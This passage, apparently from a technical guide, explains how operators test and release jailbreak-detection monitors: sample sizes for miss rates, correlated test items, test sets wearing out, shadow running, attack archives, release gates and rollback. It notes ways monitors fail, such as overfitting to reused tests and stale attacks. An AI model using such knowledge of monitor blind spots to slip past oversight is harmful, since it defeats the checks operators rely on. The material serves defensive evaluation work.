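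Each attack family needs its own sample. With only 40 stored examples from a family, an operator can't show that the monitor's miss rate is below about 7%, even if the monitor catches all of them. Showing a miss rate below 1% in each of 50 families takes 299 attacks per family, or 14,950 in total. To have 95% confidence in all 50 conclusions at once, the operator needs 688 attacks per family, or 34,400 in total.

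These calculations assume that the test items are independent. Suppose 299 attacks come from 13 jailbreak templates, each combined with 23 harmful questions. If the monitor reacts only to the template, the test contains 13 independent items, and catching every attack supports only the claim that the miss rate is below about 21%. Test sets made of generated variants have the same problem.

Measuring a drift detector's false alarm rate takes a long test. To show that a detector averages fewer than one false alarm every 13 days, the operator needs about 39 days of stable traffic without any alarm.

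### Why one test set wears out

Choosing monitor versions by their results on the same test set gradually fits the monitor to that set, even if nobody trains on it. Suppose the operator tests a new version every week for a year on the same 299 attacks, and all 52 versions have a true miss rate of 20% and make independent mistakes. By chance, the best of them would miss only about 15% of the test attacks. An operator who picked it would expect an improvement of five percentage points and get none. Successive versions of a real monitor make many of the same mistakes, so the effect would be smaller.

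If developers read the attacks a monitor missed in a test and add them to its training data, the monitor benefits, but the test can no longer measure how well the monitor detects attacks it wasn't trained on. The attacks also become outdated, so after a year the test may be a poor measure of how well the monitor detects current jailbreaks.

An operator who tests 52 versions can keep the chance of wrongly passing any of them below 5% by allowing each test an error probability of 0.05/52. To show a miss rate below 1%, each test then needs 692 attacks instead of 299. This works if the versions don't depend on earlier test results. If developers use those results to design the next version, the operator needs new test items. One option is to keep a second set that developers never see, report only pass or fail from it, and replace it regularly.

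### Checks before and after a release

Tests on recorded streams can rule out a bad update rule, but the operator also needs to check each new version the rule produces, and different checks find different problems.

In shadow running, the new version scores live traffic while the old one still makes the decisions. At 1,000 prompts an hour, a monitor with a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag about 24 of the 24,000 prompts it sees in a day. With so few flags, the estimated rate could be anywhere between about 0.06% and 0.14%, so a week is better. Reviewers can save time by reading only the prompts on which the two versions disagree. Shadow running can't show how attackers will respond once the new version starts blocking them.

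The operator should test each new version on a fixed archive of attacks and report results separately for each attack family. The new version has to catch the stored attacks that earlier versions caught. The test should exclude examples replayed in training, and the operator should split each family by template or campaign so that near-copies don't appear in both the training data and the test. The operator should compare the new version with the original as well as the version it replaces, to catch small losses that add up over several updates.

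For a *fresh audited sample*, people label a random sample of recent traffic, including prompts that raised no alarm. Reviewing 2,995 prompts takes one person three days at 1,000 a day and tests the false positive rate on current requests. The sample would contain an average of 0.3 attacks, so it provides almost no information about missed attacks. The archive contains plenty of attacks, but they are all old, so an operator needs both the archive and the fresh sample.

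A release gate makes these checks binding by blocking any version that fails one. A 2026 master's thesis from Alabama built a gate into a system that automatically updates text classifiers. The system measures how far the text has drifted, retrains the classifier on the most drifted examples and rejects unsafe updates before they go into use. On Amazon electronics reviews and HuffPost news stories, it clearly outperformed the original classifier. It also needed much less computation and labelling than training a new classifier each year or retraining on all past data. Results on product reviews and news don't show whether such a gate would stop an attacker who tries to get a harmful update through.

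A gate that is too strict can also be dangerous. If a slight rise in false positives causes it to block an update that catches a new jailbreak, the old version stays in use and keeps missing the attack. The operator can limit this risk by deciding in advance who may approve an exception and how long the exception may last.

Some failures will appear only after release, so the old version should stay ready to run, with its own threshold and reference. The operator can keep it scoring traffic in shadow mode for a few weeks and compare the two versions every day. It is also worth practising a rollback before one is needed, by switching back to the old version, rerunning the archive, and checking that the results match those from before the update.
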